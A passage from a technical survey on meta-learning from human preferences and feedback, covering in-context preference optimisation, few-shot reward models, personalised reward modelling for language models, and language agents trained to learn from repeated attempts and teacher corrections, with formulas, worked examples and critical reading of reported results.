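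$$\sum \log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log T(a^+ \mid s, D) - \lambda \log T(a^- \mid s, D)\big]\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Dong and colleagues added the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, because without it the policy could satisfy the objective while giving most of its probability to other, possibly worse, actions. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight has no effect and only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 score the same as 0.02 and 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bracket is 0.09 in the first case and −1.61 in the second, so the objective favors making the preferred action likely.

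A single label for two trajectories does not show which actions were good. In-context reward generation (ICRG) therefore trains a transformer $R(s, a \mid D^T)$ to estimate a reward for each step, by maximising

$$\sum \log \sigma\left(\sum_{h} R(s_h^+, a_h^+ \mid D^T) - \sum_{h} R(s_h^-, a_h^- \mid D^T)\right),$$

where the plus signs mark the preferred trajectory. The estimated rewards then serve as training data for an existing in-context method that can learn from imperfect behaviour. On a new task, ICRG takes one labelled pair of trajectories and one trajectory without labels, adds estimated rewards to the latter, and gives it to the policy as context.

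### What the comparisons contributed

Dong and colleagues tested the methods on new goals in the Dark Room grid and new target positions for Meta-World's robot arm. In Dark Room, DPT did best, as expected, since it had access to true rewards and best actions. The step-wise preference methods matched it when the context came from a good policy. On the robot arm, ICPO outperformed both DPT and DP²T. ICRG, the trajectory version, was weaker, but it consistently beat DP²T and improved on the behaviour in its context when that behaviour was poor or mediocre. The preference methods also considerably outperformed an ordinary algorithm that trained from scratch for 1,000 episodes on each test task.

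These results do not show how much the agents learned from the comparisons, because the trajectories in the context came partly from policies built with some knowledge of the test task. In Dark Room, for example, the behaviour policy took the best action some of the time, so its path tends to reveal where the goal is, regardless of the labels. That probably explains how the trajectory version can work with a single label, which alone could only divide the possible goals into two groups. A new user would not normally have recordings of an agent already trained to do what they want.

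The robot-arm results are even harder to interpret because Dong and colleagues list the target's position among the agent's observations, so the policy can find the target without comparisons.

The bandit experiment is a cleaner test. The agent had to find the best of 20 arms using up to 200 comparisons in each context. In one condition, the arms in each comparison were chosen at random, so the agent could learn about the task only from the answers. ICPO found good arms considerably faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a strong standard algorithm for this problem. It also did well when other policies had chosen the arms, although it had trained only on random pairs.

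The number of comparisons also makes this approach harder to use with people. One step-wise context can contain 100 answers in Dark Room and 150 on the robot arm, compared with ANOLE's ten. Each answer requires knowing which action is better in the long run. The simulated user calculated this from an optimal policy. Dong and colleagues suggest step-wise comparisons for cases where a program can easily judge individual decisions.

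Training needs far more comparisons than adapting to a new task. The trajectory version used 5,000 labelled pairs for each of 80 tasks in Dark Room, or 400,000 in total. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need roughly 330 to 560 hours to label them. The step-wise version used up to 8 million labels. Dong and colleagues argue that the same amount of labelling is more useful when it covers many tasks, since the agent then needs few comparisons on each new one.

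They also tested whether language models could do the labelling. Several open Qwen2.5 models performed poorly because they miscounted the steps spent at the goal. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 pairs correctly when it could run code. The prompt included the goal's location, so the test measured whether the model could apply a known goal, not whether it could guess what a user wants.

### How the three approaches compare

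| | ANOLE | POEM | In-context preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Experience with true rewards; also works with comparisons alone | Experience with true rewards | Recorded trajectories with comparison labels |
| Input on a new task | 10 comparisons, chosen by the agent | Up to 10 comparisons, chosen by the agent | Existing recordings with 1 trajectory label or 100–150 step labels |
| Protection against errors | Allows for any 2 wrong answers in 10; tested with up to 30% errors | Guarantee weakens as errors increase | No explicit limit; trains on imperfect simulated labels |
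| Source of answers | Simulated users and a human trial with assigned goals | Tests on simulated robots | Simulated users; a pilot with language models |

ANOLE is the best-supported method for a new user who will answer only a few questions. It chooses its own questions, tolerates users' careless mistakes, and has worked with human answers, although only on simple running tasks. Dong and colleagues leave active questioning to future work, so their agent cannot ask a user about the point it is most unsure of. Their approach may suit a product that already has many recorded comparisons from each user.

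All three approaches rely on behaviour learned in meta-training. If none of ANOLE's 18 candidates suits the user, more questions will only identify the least bad one. Changing the policy itself can avoid this limit. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* uses the comparisons to learn the new task's reward function, then trains a policy on that reward. It argues that adapting a policy directly from human feedback often leads to difficult optimisation problems.

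## Fitting a reward model to one person

An agent can also use a person's answers to learn a reward model of what that person values. It then practises using the model's rewards, or uses the model to pick the best of several candidate behaviours. This means the agent isn't limited to behaviours it already knows, but a robot has to practise any new behaviour, and mistakes in the reward model affect what it practises.

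### Pretraining on ten earlier tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh apply MAML to the reward model and leave the policy to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Predicting which of two clips a person will prefer is a supervised problem, so the inner step avoids noisy policy gradients. Meta-training uses comparisons from earlier tasks, with the Bradley–Terry model to predict the answers. On a new task, the agent repeats four steps:

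1. The robot acts and stores its experience.
2. The person compares a few pairs of short clips.
3. The reward model returns to its meta-trained weights and adapts to all the answers so far.
4. The agent recalculates the rewards of its stored experience with the adapted model and continues training its policy.

The reset in step 3 matters because MAML trains one set of weights for fast adaptation. A version that kept updating the weights after each round instead of resetting them did worse.

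Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on 10 kinds of Meta-World task and tested on six others, using simulated answers. They compared their method with PEBBLE, which learns each reward from scratch. They gave both methods a twentieth of the answers PEBBLE had originally used, from 200 for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. Their method succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful. PEBBLE needed the original number of answers to do about as well.

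The reduction in comparisons applies only to the new task. Pretraining used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the 10 tasks, or 1.5 million in total. A person answering one every three to five seconds would need roughly 1,250 to 2,080 hours to provide them.

In the trials with people, one expert gave up to 64 answers per policy for closing a window and up to 100 for closing a door. PEBBLE could not learn to close the window from this feedback, but the pretrained method could. PEBBLE made some progress on the door, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. Pretraining on earlier tasks had favoured grasping the handle first, which may have made closing the door harder for the pretrained method to learn.

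Three more users, all familiar with robot learning, trained a simulated arm to reach a target with 48 answers per policy. The pretrained method beat PEBBLE for all four people. Its performance started to decline when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. As in the trials of Christiano and colleagues and of ANOLE, the answers could be checked against a known goal.

The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm. These policies had apparently learned from simulated answers, up to 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 cm from two reaching targets, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. The block ended an average of 18.8 and 5.6 cm from its two targets, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm. These distances were shorter than PEBBLE's for all four targets, but they all exceeded the researchers'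 limits for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

### Questions people cannot answer

The trials with people revealed a problem with choosing the most informative questions. The agent keeps three reward models and asks about the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most. The two clips in a pair often looked identical to people, for example because the robot's joints were in only slightly different positions.

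A question that would be informative if answered correctly can therefore give the agent little information when the person often makes mistakes. Suppose the agent considers both answers equally likely. A reliably correct answer would give it one bit of information, but if the person is wrong a quarter of the time, the expected information falls to 0.19 bits. If the agent is already 90% sure of the answer to another question, but the person can answer it without error, the expected information is 0.47 bits, more than twice as much.

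Hejna and Sadigh let users skip difficult questions, chose more pairs at random, and trained the policy more between rounds. Pretraining also helped because the robot soon began to touch and move objects, so users could compare a closed door with an open one, while PEBBLE often showed them two similar arm positions. On the Meta-World tasks, the expert skipped fewer of the pretrained method's questions and answered more of them correctly.

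A simulated user that compares exact returns never has this difficulty, because it can detect any difference, however small. Tests with such a user therefore overestimate the value of choosing questions by disagreement.

### Each user as a task

Language models are usually trained with one reward model for everybody. If 70% of people prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons scores short answers higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and a language model trained on those scores learns to give everyone short answers. Meta-learning instead groups comparisons by user and treats each user as a task, with some of the user's comparisons used to adapt the reward model and the rest to test it.

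Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user by a vector $z$, much as PEARL represents a task. An encoder turns the user's comparisons $\mathcal{D}_h$ into a Gaussian distribution over $z$, and the reward model takes $z$ as an additional input. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \mathcal{D}_h)}\big[\log p(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \mathcal{D}_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

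where $y$ records which of $s_A$ and $s_B$ the user preferred. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second keeps the distribution close to a standard prior $p(z)$. The method, variational preference learning (VPL), needs several answers from each user but no personal details.

One policy can also take $z$ as an input and serve all users, but the size of the learned rewards then causes trouble. If a user's answers are perfectly consistent, larger differences in reward always fit them better, so training may give one user much larger rewards than another. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data:

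$$r(s_A, z) = \mathbb{E}_{s_B}\big[p(s_A \succ s_B \mid z)\big].$$

This value always lies between 0 and 1. In a simulated control task, choosing the questions whose answers should reveal the most about $z$ achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

To test VPL on language models, Poddar and colleagues created two artificial users, one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest one. With a reward model based on Llama 2, VPL predicted 76.4% of their choices, while a single pooled model predicted 47.2%. But they had removed the comparisons on which the two users agreed, so a pooled model could hardly do better than chance. With four artificial users and a smaller model, VPL predicted 61.5% of choices and the pooled model 53.5%. Real people agree on many questions and differ in more ways than these users did.

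### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested several personalised reward models on comparisons from real people. Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives each user $i$ a weighted sum of shared base rewards. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

$$r_{w_i}(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, \phi_k(x, y).$$

The base rewards $\phi_k$ are small networks that take their input from an existing reward model. The main experiments use only two of them, so adapting to a user means changing two numbers. Adding more base rewards brought no clear benefit.

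The inner loop takes one gradient step on the weights, starting from shared values $w_0$. Suppose $w_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the user prefers a response that scores one point higher than the alternative on the first base reward and one point lower on the second. Both responses start with the same total score, so the predicted probability of the user's choice is 0.5. The gradient step adds $\alpha \times 0.5$ to the first weight and subtracts the same amount from the second. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights become $(1, 0)$ and the predicted probability rises to 0.73.

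The outer loop improves both $w_0$ and the base rewards, using comparisons that the inner loop did not see. It gives extra weight to users whom the adapted model still predicts badly. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss for user $i$ after adaptation, it minimises

$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right) \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\tau$ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the users from the easier half, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. With $\tau = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a user with a loss of 1.1 gets a weight of 0.73 and one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.27. The main experiments process two users at a time, so "hard to fit" only means harder than one other person. Larger batches of up to eight users helped the worst-served tenth but lowered average accuracy.

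The researchers used two datasets, PRISM and Reddit TLDR. PRISM contains conversations in which people compared responses from language models. The researchers used data from 1,287 of its users, with about six conversations each, half for training or adaptation and half for testing. Reddit TLDR contains comparisons between summaries of posts, with about 3,750 comparisons from each of 40 annotators. The methods could use 50 of these comparisons to adapt to each new annotator.

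The table shows how many choices each method predicted correctly for users outside the training set. LoRe also combines base rewards but does not meta-learn its starting weights. The Reddit scores come from training with 100 comparisons per annotator.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model, no personalisation | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
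| Meta Reward Modeling, same inputs | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer inputs | 65.2% | 69.6% |

VPL had a large advantage with artificial users but none with real ones. Meta Reward Modeling scored highest, but its best result uses inputs from a newer reward model, which predicts people's choices better even without personalisation. When Meta Reward Modeling and the pooled model use the same inputs, Meta Reward Modeling scores 0.7 points higher on PRISM and 1.2 points higher on Reddit TLDR.

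### What such a small gain means

On PRISM, the method predicts about seven more choices correctly per 1,000. Training a pooled model on other users' comparisons helped far more, since the existing reward model predicted only 59.5% of choices on its own. Cai and colleagues tested their method with parts removed one at a time, but none of these versions used the shared starting weights without adapting them. Part of the gain might therefore come from better base rewards rather than personalisation.

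A small average gain from personalisation could still be a large share of what is possible. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on one comparison in ten and agree on the rest. A pooled model that always predicts the majority answer is wrong on 3% of answers, so even perfect personalisation could raise accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Inconsistent answers would reduce the possible gain further.

Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly for the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This low score may be mostly due to chance. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for every user, and each user had ten independent test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. The number of comparisons varies in practice, but three conversations per person are too few to tell whether a user's low score reflects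 chance or a poor fit. The extra weight on hard users raised this group's score by only 0.7 points.

Prediction accuracy also does not show whether people would notice a difference. Cai and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a language model or choose its responses.

### Adapting the language model directly

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, avoid a separate reward model. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts a user's earlier comparisons $D$ into the language model's input, followed by a new question $x$. Training uses another comparison from the same user, with $y^+$ as the preferred response and $y^-$ as the rejected one, and minimises

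$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, D)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, D)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The two logarithms measure how much training has changed the probability of each response relative to a reference model. The loss pushes the difference between them towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. As in direct preference optimisation, each logarithm serves as the reward for its response, so the same model can also write responses for the user with no change to its weights.

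Eight comparisons can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user, so the model has to rely heavily on what it learned in training. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Training favours descriptions closer to the true one.

The training users are simulated. For general questions, Singh and colleagues generated 1,500 personas, varying in age, gender and location. Language models wrote responses from several viewpoints, such as learning to cook from videos or from a class. A language model then chose between pairs of responses as each persona would. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where its choice changed with the order.

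The first personas were too vague to have consistent preferences. The same persona might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and steakhouses in the next. The researchers had a language model add details to a persona's description whenever it did not settle a choice. This reduced the entropy of the labels, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13, where random choices would give 0.69. Consistent users make it easier to learn to adapt, but real users have no description that settles every choice.

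A language model compared responses to new questions from new personas and judged which suited the persona better. The table shows how often it preferred each method's responses to those of the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training, no personalisation | 72.4% |
| Original model shown the user's comparisons | 63.2% |
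| VPL | 67.3% |
| FSPO with 8 comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9% |

Much of FSPO's improvement over the original model therefore doesn't require personalisation. FSPO scored 72.1% with four comparisons, no better than ordinary preference training, and outperformed it only with eight.

Singh and colleagues then tested the model with 50 people recruited online, who had no particular goal in mind and judged responses by their own taste. Each person first compared some pairs of responses, then chose between a personalised response and a baseline on 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised response to the original model's 68% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on varied responses 72% of the time.

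This is better evidence than trials in which people judge by an assigned goal, and it shows that training on simulated users can produce responses real people like. But the human study did not compare these responses with ones from ordinary preference training, which had done well in the simulated test, or with ones adapted to somebody else's answers, so some of the 68% may not come from personalisation. The questions were also about everyday recommendations, and the researchers avoided political and moral values.

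### What response times add

A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) shows how this can mislead a transformer that adapts to comparisons in its input. In the paper's model, a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$. The user prefers the second of two options with probability $\sigma(\tilde\phi^\top\theta)$, where $\tilde\phi$ is the difference in their features.

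Their proof concerns a simple transformer with one linear attention layer. It multiplies each answer, +1 or −1, by that comparison's feature differences, and averages the results. With enough answers, this average approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\tilde\phi^\top\theta\right)\tilde\phi\right].$$

The transformer then has to recover $\theta$ from $\mu$ by a fixed linear rule. Because the tanh function flattens out as preferences get stronger, no single linear rule can do this for every user, even with unlimited answers.

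Suppose each question changes one feature by one unit, and the rule is correct for weights of 1. The rule then estimates a weight of 2 as about 1.65 and a weight of 4 as about 2.09. A user with weights of 4 and 2 would like an option that gains one unit of the first feature but loses 1.5 units of the second, since $4 - 3 = 1$. The transformer predicts the opposite, since $2.09 - 2.47 = -0.38$.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen users from comparisons alone is fundamentally impossible, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer unexpected choices when their preferences are stronger, so a more flexible learner could recover the weights from enough answers. In practice, this takes many answers. In 20 choices, a user with a preference of strength 4 would reject the preferred option about 0.4 times on average, and one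 with a preference of strength 2.09 about 2.2 times. If people never made unexpected choices, even unlimited answers to the same question would not reveal the strength.

Response times can help because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, $d$, with random fluctuations. The person answers when the total reaches $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ or $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The average answer $z$ and the average time $t$ are then

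$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(d/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

Dividing the average answer by twice the average time cancels the tanh and gives the correct strength, $d$. The average answer and time are 0.462 and 0.231 for $d = 1$, and 0.964 and 0.120 for $d = 4$.

In simulations, a GPT-2 model trained on answers alone predicted 92.5% of choices for familiar kinds of user and 69.4% for unfamiliar ones. Adding response times changed these figures to 90.5% and 87.5%. The researchers then used real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. The features came from each person's earlier ratings of the foods, and the test users were a few participants left out of training.

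| Example choices provided | Answers alone | Answers and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The result is encouraging because these participants were expressing their own tastes. However, the researchers treated the group left out of training as one kind of user. Their theory also averages answers and response times over many people with the same reward, whereas an assistant usually has one answer per question from one person. Response times would be harder to interpret for long written responses, because a slow answer might only mean that the user was still reading.

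### Preferences that depend on the situation

A reward model can also be wrong because the same preference calls for different behaviour in different situations. Someone who wants a robot to stay away from a hot stove may not care how close it gets when the stove is off. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates how much a person values something from how much it matters in the current situation.

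The method starts with features that people can understand, such as distance from the stove, scaled from 0 to 1. A small network turns each one into a calibrated feature $\phi'_i(\phi_i(s), s)$, which also depends on the rest of the state $s$. The reward is a weighted sum of these calibrated features. With the stove off, the network might map distances of 0.2 and 0.9 to the same value, so moving closer doesn't change the reward. With the stove hot, it might map them to 0.1 and 0.9. If the user gives this feature a weight of 2, moving from 0.9 to 0.2 then lowers the reward by 1.6.

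To train the network, the robot shows the user two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single feature. The user can also answer that there is no difference, which teaches the robot when a feature stops mattering. The user then compares whole situations to set the weights. The robot can reuse a calibrated feature when the weights change, so the user doesn't have to teach it about stoves again for a new task.

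With simulated users and only 5 to 10 comparisons for the new reward, this method was up to 15% more accurate than models trained on several tasks at once. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features. The method also used 100 earlier comparisons about each individual feature.

Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about carrying utensils near a person and near a stove. Each answered 50 practice questions and then 100 questions per feature, in a session of 70 to 90 minutes. Without knowing which was which, they rated versions of the features trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. All three versions got significantly better ratings than the original feature, and the ratings levelled off after 50 answers.

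For distance from a person, six of the twelve participants shared a general preference and the other six described five variants. For distance from the stove, seven shared a preference and five had their own variants. Starting from the shared preference could therefore spare many people most of the questions, but others would still need to teach the robot themselves. The participants judged the learned features in a graphical interface and did not see a robot act on them. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not ask them to rate features trained by somebody else.

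## Training language agents to learn from attempts and corrections

A language model can adapt without a reward model or any change to its weights, because the text in its context affects what it writes next. That text might be a record of a failed attempt, a note on what went wrong, or a correction from a user. This is the same mechanism as in RL², with words in place of a memory vector. Ordinary language models already do this to some extent, but often badly. Since late 2025, several groups have used meta-RL to train them to do it better.

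### Three linked attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, which gives a language model up to three attempts at each task:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. It starts again from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context.

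The trial ends with the first success or the third failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning would score each attempt separately, so a failed attempt would earn nothing even if it revealed how to succeed. LaMer also credits each action with part of the reward from later attempts. With $N$ attempts numbered from 0, the return for the action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

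where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of the whole of attempt $m$. A success earns a reward of 10. If the agent succeeds on its third attempt and $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, the actions in the first attempt receive a return of 3.6, those in the second 6, and those in the third 10 (ignoring the discount within attempts). The reward from the next attempt also trains the written reflections.

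The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ controls how much the agent explores. Suppose one policy solves 45% of tasks on its first attempt but repeats its mistakes after a failure. Another tries less certain moves, so it solves only 35% at first, but it then solves half of the remaining tasks on its second attempt. Counting a success as 1 and ignoring the third attempt, the first policy has an expected return of 0.45 and the second has

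$$0.35 + \gamma_{\text{traj}} \times 0.65 \times 0.5 = 0.35 + 0.325\,\gamma_{\text{traj}}.$$

When $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0, only the first attempt counts, and when it is 1, a late success counts as much as an early one. The exploring policy is better whenever $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above about 0.31. The highest value isn't always best in practice. Jiang and colleagues got their best results with 0.6 on two of their test environments and 0.9 on MineSweeper, where the player has to open cells to locate the mines.

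### The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

The LaMer experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on MineSweeper, Sokoban (a puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets) and Webshop (a simulated shop where it has to find a product that fits a description). For each training task, LaMer ran eight trials of three attempts each, and ordinary reinforcement learning ran 24 independent attempts, so both had the same amount of experience. The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary method.

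| Tasks solved | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, first attempt | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary RL, within three attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, with earlier attempts and reflections in context | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Given three attempts, LaMer beat the ordinary agent by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11 for Sokoban and swaps the other two figures.) The difference was largest after a first failure. On the second attempt at MineSweeper, LaMer solved 40% of the boards it had failed the first time, while the ordinary agent solved 6% of its own failed boards. But LaMer did worse on the first attempt in two of the three environments, so the ordinary agent would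 be better for a user who needs the first answer to be right.

Giving the ordinary agent the same kind of memory reduced LaMer's advantage to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on MineSweeper. Some of the remaining advantage may come from variety, since LaMer's attempts varied more than the ordinary agent's. Jiang and colleagues do not report a baseline with LaMer's memory cleared between attempts, which would separate the effect of variety from that of learning.

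An agent trained with only written reflections in its memory solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles, while one trained with only the raw records of past attempts solved 34.8%, fewer than an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The reflections therefore seem to help. They also worked slightly better alone than together with the records, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused.

LaMer took about twice as long to train, because each attempt has to wait for the previous one to finish.

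### Harder and unfamiliar tasks

LaMer kept its lead when the researchers added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper, although both methods did worse. At the hardest settings, it led by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agents trained on four kinds of chore, including cleaning and heating objects, and were then tested on two new ones. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and on 50.2% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. The new chores take place in the same kind of house and use similar commands, so these results show transfer to related tasks but give little evidence of transfer to unrelated ones.

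Later methods apply the same idea in other settings. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains search agents across linked attempts. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents against a pool of opponents and bases the training signal on the final episode's reward, so the agents can explore in earlier episodes.

### Learning the instructions for self-improvement

LaMer changes the model's weights during meta-training, which customers can't do if they can access a model only through a company's interface. *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the weights unchanged and improves a set of written instructions instead.

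Meta-TTL uses two language models, an actor and a meta-agent. The actor attempts the task, and after each attempt the meta-agent reads the record and rewrites the actor's instructions. Meta-TTL learns the meta-prompt, which is the meta-agent's own set of instructions for diagnosing failures and choosing what advice to give.

The inner loop is a session of three or six attempts at one task. Its score gives later attempts more weight:

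$$\text{W-AUC} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, J(\tau_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, J_{\max}},$$

where $J(\tau_k)$ is the reward on attempt $k$ and $J_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. An agent that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 out of 1 on successive attempts gets 0.67, while one that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.33, although their averages are the same.

The outer loop is a search over text and does not use gradients. A language model reads a session from a training task and proposes a revised meta-prompt. The system tries the proposal on a set of validation tasks and adopts it if

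$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{s_h^{\text{new}} - s_h^{\text{old}}}{\sigma_h} > 0,$$

where $s_h$ is the W-AUC on task $h$ and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of past scores on that task. Dividing by $\sigma_h$ prevents tasks with large swings in score from dominating. Suppose a new meta-prompt gains 0.10 on a task where scores typically vary by 0.20, and loses 0.02 on one where they vary by 0.02. The average score rises, but the scaled changes are +0.5 and −1, so the system rejects the proposal.

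Lou and colleagues tested this on text adventure games (Jericho), website tasks (WebArena-Lite) and simulated customer service (τ²-bench). Gemini 3 Flash was the actor and GPT-5 was the meta-agent.

| W-AUC | No adaptation | Meta-agent, original instructions | Best rival method | Meta-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho, training games | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.323 | 0.396 |
| Jericho, new games | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.414 |
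| WebArena-Lite, familiar sites | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
| WebArena-Lite, new sites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 0.450 | 0.633 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 0.425 | 0.558 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| τ²-bench, telecom (new) | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

The second column of scores comes from the same system before meta-training, so the difference between it and the last column shows what the learned instructions added. The gain on new games is better evidence than the gain on the training games, because the meta-prompt could have stored facts about each training game. The improvement on new websites was small.

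The learned instructions are readable, and much of their advice would apply to any task. One instruction is that if the actor repeats a forbidden action, the meta-agent should consider whether the actor is ignoring its instructions before it gives the same advice again. The advice also includes keeping a strategy that works and testing uncertain ideas where a failure would do little harm. Meta-training cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark. In a separate comparison on Jericho with a smaller meta-agent, the search did better on new games than reinforcement learning on the meta-agent's weights (0.232 against 0.174), with 350 practice runs instead of 1,920.

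### When the task cannot be repeated

LaMer and Meta-TTL both restart the same task after a failure. This is fine in a game, but an agent that has sent the wrong email cannot go back and try again, and can only do better on the next one.

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) train a "reflector" model to read three or five episodes from an actor and write new instructions for it. The actor then attempts each task in a new batch of the same kind once. During meta-training, the reward comes from replaying the old batch under the new instructions. At meta-test, the reflector works on kinds of task it has not seen.

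On ALFWorld's cooling tasks, the actor succeeded 49.2% of the time with instructions from a trained reflector that read three episodes, and 42.4% with instructions from an untrained one. Each figure is for the best of ten sets of instructions, chosen by their scores on the same test tasks, so both are somewhat too high, but the comparison between them is fair. Reflectors trained on small grid games had mixed results on ALFWorld. One trained with batches of five episodes beat the untrained reflector on four of six chores, but one trained with batches of three did worse than the untrained reflector on all six.

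### Corrections from a teacher

A failed attempt may show only that something went wrong. A person can explain what, but language models do not always use the explanation. *Feedback Friction* (2025) paired models with a teacher that had the correct answers and gave high-quality feedback, but the models' accuracy still levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. For the strongest model tested, Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning, most of the remaining errors came from failure to incorporate the feedback rather than from faults in it.

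*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, introduces Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback (RL²F), a method meant to train this resistance away. It turns a maths problem into a conversation between a student and a teacher. The teacher can be a copy of the same model, because its advantage comes from seeing the reference solution. When the student answers incorrectly, the teacher points out the mistake without giving the answer, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the correct answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to rate the hints or the student's replies.

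The method would fail if the teacher told the student the answer. The researchers checked for this with a text search and a language-model judge, which together flagged an average of 0.3% of cases. That rules out widespread copying, but a detailed hint can leave the student little to work out even if it doesn't state the answer.

The researchers first trained Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics. Its first answers were about as good as those of versions trained on single answers, but it outperformed them by more with each round of feedback. The researchers then trained the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder problems. Before this training, Flash sometimes repeated the same wrong answer after a precise correction. After it, with a teacher's help, Flash nearly matched the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems.

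The training also helped outside mathematics. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on other kinds of problems when a teacher helped it.

| Test | Original model | RL on single answers | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
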